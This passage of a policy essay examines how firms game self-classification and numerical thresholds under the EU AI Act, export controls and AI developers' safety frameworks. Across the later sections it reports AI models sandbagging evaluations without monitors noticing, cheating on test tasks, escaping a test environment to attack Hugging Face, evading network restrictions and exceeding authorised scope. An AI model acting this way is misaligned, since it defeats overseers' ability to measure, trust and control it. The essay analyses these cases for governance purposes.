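| Medicare pays for patient characteristics instead of therapy minutes | Clustering at 500 and 720 minutes disappeared | Perhaps some useful therapy, and up to $1.6 billion a year in higher recorded severity | Facilities report the characteristics themselves and now gain by giving less therapy |
| Australia uses independent assessors and a new classification | Homes no longer score their own residents, and assessors usually agree | About 15,000 assessments a month, a wait for new residents, and the loss of dementia data | Assessors rely on the home's staff and records, and homes can challenge low results |
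| Gujarat assigns auditors at random, pays them centrally and checks their readings | False reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, and the dirtiest plants polluted less | About $1,300 per plant | Some plants file no audit, and nobody knows which parts are essential or whether the checkers stay honest |

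## Can AI developers choose their own legal risk category?

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells AI software in the EU first decides for itself whether the software is high-risk, and it needs no outside assessor to do so. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, polluting plants could no longer choose their own auditors. National authorities supervise the company's decision and can overturn it later. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how firms should carry out this self-assessment.

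A firm has good reason to want the lower category. The Act puts most duties on the provider, the firm that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk system must manage the product's risks throughout development, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the product meets the rules and register it in an EU database. The highest estimates of compliance costs cited in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) are €400,000 or a 17 percent increase in development costs. Actual costs may be lower, but the category boundary is still a notch, because the provider of a system just outside the high-risk category avoids nearly all of these duties.

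### The seller's stated purpose

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

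The intended purpose is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Unlike a hospital's label, which depends on a patient whom an auditor can examine, an AI system's risk label depends largely on what the provider writes about its own product. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the provider has to classify the system before selling it, and that the system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

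If a customer uses a system for a high-risk purpose that the provider did not intend, the provider's duties can pass to the customer. For example, an employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to sift job applications may become the provider of a high-risk system, with the required documentation to produce. Yew and colleagues point out that developers therefore have a reason to be "unimaginative" about how people will use their products. A narrow statement of purpose moves the legal burden to a customer who probably knows much less about the system.

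Stated purpose matters less for safety components. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition as amended in July 2026, under which a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The second condition does not depend on the purpose the provider chooses. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The provider may describe it as an energy-saving feature, but the Commission's draft treats it as a safety component because a fault could cause an explosion or fill the house with carbon monoxide.

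### The exemption that providers grant themselves

A system with a listed use can still escape the high-risk category under Article 6(3) of the Act. The provider has to show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents;
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detects patterns in past human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews them properly;
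- prepares material for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The exemption never covers profiling, which roughly means using personal data to evaluate people. A system that looks for unusual hiring decisions could qualify under the third condition, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

Small differences in what a product does can decide which side of the line it falls on. Data Protection Report describes several examples from the Commission's draft:

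| Task | Not high-risk | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a job description | Writes up tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Works out the necessary qualifications from a general description |
| Handling applications | Extracts information from CVs or schedules interviews | Ranks candidates or scores their answers |
| Allocating work | Uses availability or location | Uses reliability or responsiveness to customers |
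| Managing performance | Compiles records into a regular report for managers | Sets drivers' pay using demand, acceptance rates and passenger ratings |

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026) reports that, under the draft, labelling information "useful" or "less useful" for a human decision counts as a value judgement, which is more than a procedural task. Otherwise, a vendor could describe a ranking tool as one that merely organises applications. Many products will still fall between the draft's examples, and firms can choose the favourable reading, as hospitals can with ambiguous charts.

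### What a wrong label costs

A national authority that doubts an exemption can investigate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. If it finds that the provider misclassified the system to escape those rules, Article 80 of the Act makes the provider liable to a fine. Fines for breaching a provider's high-risk duties are capped at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Giving an authority misleading information carries a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 percent. The larger maximums of €35 million and 7 percent, which Yew and colleagues cite as a reason for firms to obey the letter of the Act, apply to prohibited practices.

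Whether these fines deter a firm depends heavily on its size. Suppose compliance would cost €400,000. A provider that misclassifies its system avoids this cost unless an authority catches it, in which case it must pay for compliance and the fine. With a fine of €15 million, misclassifying costs more on average than complying once the chance of being caught exceeds 2.6 percent (400,000 ÷ 15,400,000).

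For small and medium-sized firms, the fine is capped at the lower of the two amounts, and the July amendment extends this to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000. Misclassification would pay unless the chance of being caught were above 400,000 ÷ 460,000, or 87 percent. Small firms may also use simpler documentation, so their compliance costs should be lower, but even at €100,000 the threshold is 63 percent. The calculation leaves out lost customers and the disruption of withdrawing a product, which may worry a small firm more than the fine. But it also assumes the maximum fine, and an authority may struggle to prove why a firm chose its label.

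### Moves that researchers expect

Yew and colleagues tried to predict how firms might reduce their duties while obeying the letter of the Act. They included a move only if it seemed lawful, ran against the Act's intent and saved money. They did not measure how firms behave, and they say such moves are little documented so far because the Act is new. Most of the support for their predictions comes from other industries. Their list is therefore useful for finding weak points in the rules, but a regulator cannot use it to estimate how many firms will make these moves.

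A firm could try to avoid the high-risk category by putting a person between the software and the decision. It could say, for example, that its product only advises a recruiter, who is free to ignore it. Yew and colleagues object that people tend to rely too much on such advice, so the recruiter may approve the software's mistakes. Under the Commission's draft of May 2026, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, because it does not change what the system is for. The kind of involvement can still help a provider show that the system's task is only preparatory.

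A firm could also present an educational product as a general-purpose system that happens to be useful in schools. Under the draft, this would not help, because the authorities will treat high-risk uses as part of a system's purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples, marketing or positioning promote the excluded use. For example, a company cannot rely on small print that forbids ranking candidates if it advertises its assistant to recruitment departments with a picture of ranked candidates.

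This is a sensible fix because a seller needs advertising to bring in customers. A firm that removed every mention of recruitment would make its disclaimer more credible, but would probably also sell less to recruiters. The rule works less well where customers discover the use themselves or a salesperson suggests it privately.

The draft also covers products split into parts. Suppose one program extracts information from CVs, a second compares it with the job description and a third ranks the results. Each might look procedural on its own, but if their combined output influences who gets an interview, the authorities should judge them as a single system. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents whose actions together serve a high-risk purpose. Only a component that is genuinely separable and does not contribute to that purpose can stay outside the high-risk category. Public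 authorities cannot avoid the category by outsourcing, because the listed uses also cover private firms acting on their behalf.

Firms could still try other strategies, partly because the draft covers only how to classify systems already within the Act. A firm might run its software outside the EU and have a person there turn the output into a decision about someone in Europe. It might label commercial development as scientific research, which the Act exempts. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts may reject some of these arguments. They recommend that the EU consider having independent third parties assess risk, which would make the process more like Australia's aged-care assessments.

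The draft is not binding, and the Commission had not replaced it with a final version by 20 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The consultation stayed open until 23 July, a month past its original deadline, and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

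### What changed in July 2026

Providers that exempt themselves must still register the system. The Commission proposed abolishing this requirement in November 2025, but legislators kept it in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law of 8 July that amended the AI Act, calling it crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. However, providers no longer have to include a short summary of why the system is not high-risk or list the countries where it is available.

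The register will still name the system, describe its purpose and state which of the four conditions the provider relies on. The provider must also write down its full assessment before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see it. Journalists and researchers cannot see it, so they will learn that a company considers its hiring tool procedural, but not why. This makes false explanations harder to catch, because a rival or a rejected applicant might have recognised one that an authority with thousands of entries would miss.

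The amendment also postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed use, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. Legislators gave the lack of technical standards as one reason. The European standards bodies had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

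The new dates create another notch. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A firm that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore avoid duties that would apply to the same tool launched a month later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Legal 500 warns firms planning an early launch that a later redesign would trigger the duties. This risk limits the advantage of an early launch for software that developers update often, but it also gives them a reason to postpone a useful redesign or describe it as minor.

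### Counting operations instead of judging purpose

Regulators use numerical thresholds to classify the large AI models on which other companies build their products. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society widely. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements.

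Training compute is fairly easy to calculate. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (the pieces of text used in training). Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 63 percent of the European threshold.

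Someone who knows only the hardware can check how much computation a training run used. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10,000 of them running at 40 percent of their maximum speed reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. The company that rents out the chips has its own records of their use, so a developer would find it harder to hide a training run than to leave a doubtful use out of a product description.

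But the count is only a rough measure of what a model can do, and the relationship changes over time. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take an eighth as much compute in two years, which is far below the threshold. Epoch AI also estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, its weaker predecessor.

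A specialised model may be dangerous at a much smaller scale. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models but 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Training compute also excludes the computing a finished model uses to answer questions, though letting a model work longer can improve its answers considerably.

Yew and colleagues describe several ways to exploit this. A developer could train a large model and use its answers to teach a smaller one that performs nearly as well, a method called distillation. It could also spread training over many separate devices, which makes the total compute hard to measure. The Act's recitals partly cover distillation, because they count compute used to generate artificial training data as well as the main training run. They leave unclear whether the compute used to train the larger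 model also counts towards the smaller one.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, estimated with the usual formula. That is about a third of the European threshold, yet DeepSeek reported results close to those of leading American models. There is no sign that it was trying to avoid European duties, and the wish to save money is enough to explain why it used so little compute. Efficiency improvements that would let a firm game a compute threshold also make its models cheaper, so a capable model below the threshold is weak evidence of gaming.

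### Exceptions on both sides of the line

A developer can challenge the presumption of systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. In the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. For instance, it might show that inefficient training used a lot of compute but produced a weak model. The developer must supply the evidence, and the model keeps the label if the Commission finds the argument insufficient.

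The Commission can also give the label to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may consider test results, the size of the model and how many people and businesses use it. This makes staying just below 10²⁵ less valuable than staying just below a hospital payment threshold, which determines the price automatically. But the Commission would have to notice the model and justify its decision, and the developer controls much of the evidence. Yew and colleagues suggest that developers might choose tests that make a model look less capable, or train it to do badly on them.

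California and New York classify AI developers by both compute and revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting compute used for later fine-tuning. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York amended its RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to use similar thresholds.

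Counting affiliates' revenue stops a large company from moving its model into a small subsidiary to escape the heavier duties. Revenue is also easy to audit, but it measures a firm's ability to pay for compliance better than it measures how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train a very powerful model and remain in the lighter tier. A company whose sales grow quickly also gets up to a year's delay before the heavier duties apply, because the law uses the previous year's revenue.

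### Chips made to fit the rule

The closest observed case in AI of firms adjusting to a numerical limit involves chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule covered a chip only if its processing score was at least 4,800 and its connections to other chips could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. The processing score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value.

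Nvidia's A100 chip met both conditions, with a processing score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but slower connections. It later did the same with the faster H100, selling the H800 as the Chinese version.

| Chip | Processing score | Connections to other chips, gigabytes per second | Memory speed, terabytes per second |
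|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800, for China | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800, for China | about 15,800 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20, for China | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |

The government closed this route in October 2023 by dropping the connection speed from the test. It also added limits on processing power relative to the chip's area, to stop firms from combining several smaller chips. Exporters now needed government clearance for any chip as large as Nvidia's that scored 2,400 or more. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a score of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the limit. In December 2023 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI work in China, she was "going to control it the very next day."

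In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to export its H20 chip, and Nvidia recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the government said it would grant licences. In January 2026 it adopted a case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6.5 terabytes a second, which made Nvidia's much more powerful H200 eligible for a licence. Export clearance now depended more on the government's judgement about each sale, and a chip that failed the old numerical test could still go to an approved customer.

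### Redesign or evasion?

Nvidia designed these chips openly and lawfully. A company spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" for reduced export control. A rule that bans exports above a certain performance level permits those below it, and a manufacturer that removes the restricted ability complies with the rule. The redesign defeats the rule's purpose if it lowers the measured performance without also lowering the danger.

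The H800 did badly by that test. The 2022 limit on connection speed was meant to make it harder to combine thousands of chips for training, but DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Slower connections may have made the work harder without preventing it. The H20 is a more difficult case. Nvidia gave up about 85 percent of the H100's processing power, a real loss for anyone training a model, but the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed often limits a chip when it runs a finished model. Regulators did not measure memory speed in the 2023 rule but added it in the 2026 rule.

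The same test applies to software. A provider that removes candidate ranking from its hiring tool and keeps only the interview scheduler has made the product less risky, so the lower label is accurate. If it keeps the ranking but calls it a way of organising applications, only the label has changed. Yew and colleagues give an older example, in which European rules on genetically modified crops led seed producers to create similar plants with radiation and chemicals. This reduced the risk only if the danger came from the original method rather than from the plants themselves.

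There is much less evidence for AI models than for chips. There seems to be no published count of models just below 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, or of developers just below $500 million in revenue. Individual cases can be misleading. For example, Llama 3 70B was below the European threshold, but Meta was probably not trying to avoid the label, because within months it also released a version with 405 billion parameters, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

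A researcher could look for a surplus of models just under a threshold, as with the German birth weights and the English ambulance times. But few developers train models this large, and many no longer publish the compute they used. Outside estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would hide a cluster 10 percent below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept estimates with an error of up to 30 percent, so a developer close to the threshold has some room to choose a figure below it without obviously misreporting.

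From December 2027, providers will have to register self-exempted systems, which will make them easier to count. If providers describe most registered hiring tools as procedural but advertise them as able to find the best candidate, authorities will know to check those tools first.

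## Do developers' own capability levels hold when they become costly?

Companies that classify their own software under the EU's AI Act must use categories that legislators wrote. An AI developer with a safety framework writes its own capability levels, tests its models against them, decides which level each model has reached, and bears the cost of that decision. Even the German banks that understated their borrowers' risk had less freedom than AI developers, because a supervisor had to approve their risk models and later defaults showed how wrong the estimates were. Nobody has to approve a developer's thresholds, and a model may have a dangerous ability for years before anyone uses it to do harm.

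OpenAI has several times given a model a high label before it had proof that the model deserved one, even though one would expect developers to under-classify their models. The duties attached to the labels have slipped more clearly than the labels themselves.

### Who decides, and what a level triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, a model is High if it would make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack after only a general instruction.

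OpenAI's staff write the thresholds, and its Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own leaders, approves the reasoning behind them. Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, so refusals don't hide what it can do. The group then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs closer study. The pass marks do not bind the group, which makes a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. It also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the process. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable ones are available.

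A High label requires tighter security. In biology and cybersecurity, it also requires OpenAI to put safeguards against misuse in place before release. A Critical label requires safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, it must "halt further development".

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to work in much the same way. The December 2025 update of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, quotes version 2.2 of the policy. At each threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its protections with a set of required safeguards, and it had pledged to pause if they were not ready.

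Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that pledge, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Anthropic's page on the policy, the new version relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

OpenAI's published framework still has its halt clause, but it also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

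### Thresholds in words and in numbers

Most developers define their thresholds in words. Microsoft argues, in a passage METR quotes, that this gives useful flexibility while the science of assessing AI risk is still new. This is reasonable because fixed tests go out of date. For example, OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, and OpenAI then had to build a newer test in case the model had seen the answers in training.

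But capability levels defined in words leave a lot to the developer's judgement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could use a number instead, and Gallagher describes one that xAI adopted.

| Framework | Threshold | What the developer still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations | What counts as a bottleneck |
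| Anthropic (version 2.2), weapons | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction | How much help is significant |
| METR's example, cyberattacks | The model solves half of the challenges that would take a median expert eight hours | Which challenges to use, and how to score them |
| xAI, honesty | The model lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Which models the rule covers |

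xAI's rule forbade the release of a model above its threshold. A week after publishing it, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49 percent. One score just under a limit is weak evidence of gaming, since it could easily be chance, but the exemption for the coding model shows that a precise number is of little use if the developer also decides when it applies.

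OpenAI's framework also includes a numerical test for Critical self-improvement, which is whether a model brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months in a row. Only OpenAI has the records to check this, and it could not do so until the acceleration had already happened.

How a model is scored can matter as much as where the threshold is set. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes at a 50% success rate. In June 2026 it estimated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR called none of these figures robust.

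The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. The model would have crossed an eight-hour threshold under any of the scoring rules, but with a 40-hour threshold, its label would have depended on the rule. It isn't obvious which rule is right. A model that cheats has not done the task, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its ability. But if it cheated by breaking into the scoring software, counting the attempt as a failure ignores a skill that matters a great deal for cybersecurity.

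The model's behaviour may also distort the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers told Astra to underperform in evaluations, it could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no sign that Astra did this unprompted. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must find a way round such underperformance or assume a conservative upper bound. Setting that bound is another matter of judgement.

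### Changing the levels and changing the duties

A developer that finds its levels inconvenient can rewrite them. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said had played no practical role. It also stopped assigning levels for persuasion, saying the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear risks and a model's ability to copy itself to a list for further research. These reasons may well be sincere, but a model can now become much more persuasive without reaching any level, and outsiders have lost the Medium label, which might have shown that a model was approaching High.

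Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk, but would now consider releasing high-risk models with adequate safeguards, and perhaps critical-risk ones if a rival had already released something similar. The change for High models was smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework judged a release by the risk that remained after safeguards. A dangerous model could therefore be labeled Medium if its safeguards were good enough. The new framework labels the model's ability and assesses the safeguards separately. This makes the label harder to lower, but release now depends more on whether the safeguards are judged good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, argues that the standard for safeguards is too vague to be much of a commitment.

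Anthropic changed its policy so that reporting that a model has crossed a threshold no longer commits the company to stop. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, defended the change by saying that the company could not bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

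Karnofsky's account describes a notch, in which crossing the line takes a developer from business as usual to a commercially devastating slowdown. Dropping the pledge removes much of the reason to understate a model's ability. In Frankel and Kartik's model, lower stakes make reported scores more informative, and Anthropic's labels may become more reliable for the same reason. But the labels protect the public less, because Anthropic can now report a dangerous ability accurately and continue without slowing down.

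Laws that enforce these frameworks may encourage firms to promise less. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to meet its requirements. Gallagher says this document defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards. OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for its legal duties, while describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. A firm with two such documents has a reason to keep its demanding promises out of the legally binding one. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, is an advocacy group that tracks broken safety commitments, so it is likely to notice failures more readily than successes.

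A developer can also narrow its duties by how it interprets them. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. Its framework requires such a model to have safeguards against acting harmfully on its own before OpenAI uses it internally on a large scale. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet this requirement, but said the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models able to work autonomously for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

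Two critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text, and it mostly supports them. The column of required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, although the risk description beside it mentions long-range autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, the duty to apply the safeguards might never take effect, because it depends on an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably test for. OpenAI kept the High label in this case but did less than the label seemed to require.

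Developers can avoid a new label by not testing a new version. In February 2026 Google released an updated reasoning mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6 percent on a set of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said Google had done further tests, which it did not publish. Gallagher suspects the mode was already running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google announced a week later.

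### The decision on Astra

The strongest evidence that OpenAI acts on its labels is its handling of Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used for the monitored work.

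On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI made the label definite. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It had also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI could have defended a lower label. The main test for Critical refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", while the examples that OpenAI published involved browser software and an operating system. A firm that wanted the lower label could have argued that these were too few. Unlike the German banks, OpenAI used its discretion to choose the label that brought more duties.

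Because of the label, when OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it reserved the most advanced cybersecurity functions for a small group of testers. Ordinary users got a version whose safeguards could block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own halt clause. Work on Astra continued wherever it met the new controls. OpenAI can argue that this was enough, because the clause requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, and does not require anyone else to see or approve them. But the framework also stated that OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. OpenAI promised a revision on 18 August but appears to have released Astra without publishing one. On 28 September, *Towards safety cases for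 frontier AI training* reported that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it wanted for large training runs.

The timing also helped OpenAI. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and declared Astra Critical four days later, by which time it considered the safeguards sufficient. So OpenAI never officially had a Critical model without adequate safeguards. The timing may not have been deliberate, since the tests took time and OpenAI had already tightened its controls while the label was uncertain. But a developer that chooses when to announce a label has some control over whether the most burdensome duty ever applies.

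The label also did not cause all of the delay. In July, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gives that incident as a reason for the two-week pause, although Astra was not involved. OpenAI might therefore have paused even if it had rated Astra High.

In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters. The problem was the model's behaviour rather than a new capability level. This is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a release for safety, but weaker evidence that its capability levels make it do so.

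According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's November publication *Managing frontier AI risk*, another incident occurred on 20 September, when a model in training got around its network restrictions through a configuration error. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It was again responding to an event rather than to a capability level.

### Caution, protection or advertisement?

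OpenAI had labelled models on incomplete evidence before Astra, too. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that uses websites and software on the user's behalf, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice the necessary help. It also labelled GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution.

Caution is the most obvious explanation. If too low a label could contribute to a catastrophe and too high a label only delays a product, a careful firm will choose the higher one when in doubt. But a high label can also serve a firm's interests.

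A cautious label may protect a developer from blame, because after an accident it can point out that it warned everyone. The label may also please the outside bodies that grade the developer's framework. But warnings can also be used against the developer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had tested models "it knew to be dangerous" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The attorney general also noted that OpenAI had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI disputes the allegations, and the suit came too late to influence the Astra label. But if courts treat a high label as an admission, developers will have a new reason to avoid one.

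A high label may also attract customers, because it suggests to companies that the model could help them find their own weaknesses before an attacker does. On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, to selected security customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists the achievements that OpenAI announced with it, including finding 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as serious and writing working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

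All three motives favour a high label in cybersecurity, so another high label there would not help to distinguish between them. Labels for abilities that nobody wants to buy would be a better test. If advertising were the main motive, OpenAI should be quick to announce a high level in cybersecurity and slow to announce one for help with weapons. The high biology label of July 2025 is evidence against that motive, although knowledge of biology also appeals to drug companies.

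If OpenAI mainly wanted protection from blame, its labels should follow incidents and lawsuits more closely than test results. Astra's label came soon after the Hugging Face attack, but the two precautionary High labels came before it. OpenAI now knows that a prosecutor may quote its warnings. If it assigns lower labels or uses vaguer language for similar test results in its next few classifications, fear of blame probably matters.

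OpenAI's caution would be most convincing where it accepted a disadvantage that brought it no customers or legal protection. Internal records could show this, especially cases in which the advisory group recommended a higher label and the leadership agreed despite a delay. They would also show how often the group decided that a model was just below a threshold. Outsiders mostly see the high labels, so they can't tell how many models were labelled too low, just as the auditors who checked only claims for severe malnutrition couldn't tell how often severity was understated.

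A second opinion would help more than any statement about motives. An outside team could test the same models with the same access and assign its own levels without knowing OpenAI's, much as engineering colleges repeated the auditors' readings in Gujarat. OpenAI has begun to let four organisations, including METR, work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they will examine its models' alignment, its training and its monitoring. Their task does not seem to include deciding whether OpenAI chose the right capability level.

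On the present evidence, caution best explains the biology label, and it probably contributed to the other labels. But none of these cases shows what OpenAI would do if declaring an ability would hurt its business and it could not sell that ability. Critical self-improvement comes closest to such an ability, since a developer that declared it might have to stop the work that keeps it ahead of its competitors.

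### A limit that every developer would share

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability limits for all leading developers. A developer would have to prove that its safeguards were adequate before a model exceeded a limit. This would answer Kaplan's objection, because a firm that kept its promise would no longer fall behind those that had made none. Some firms slow down without such a rule. Anthropic recently delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

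OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Perplexity also depends on how the model divides up the text. Suppose one model cuts a passage into 130 pieces and has a perplexity of 10. A second model that predicts the whole passage equally well, but cuts it into 100 pieces, has a perplexity of 10 to the power of 1.3, or about 20, and so looks much weaker than the first.

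OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and that it misses improvements from letting a model reason step by step. A developer close to the limit could therefore make its model more capable by improving its reasoning, without changing its perplexity. OpenAI has published its own models' scores to encourage a common measure, but they come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

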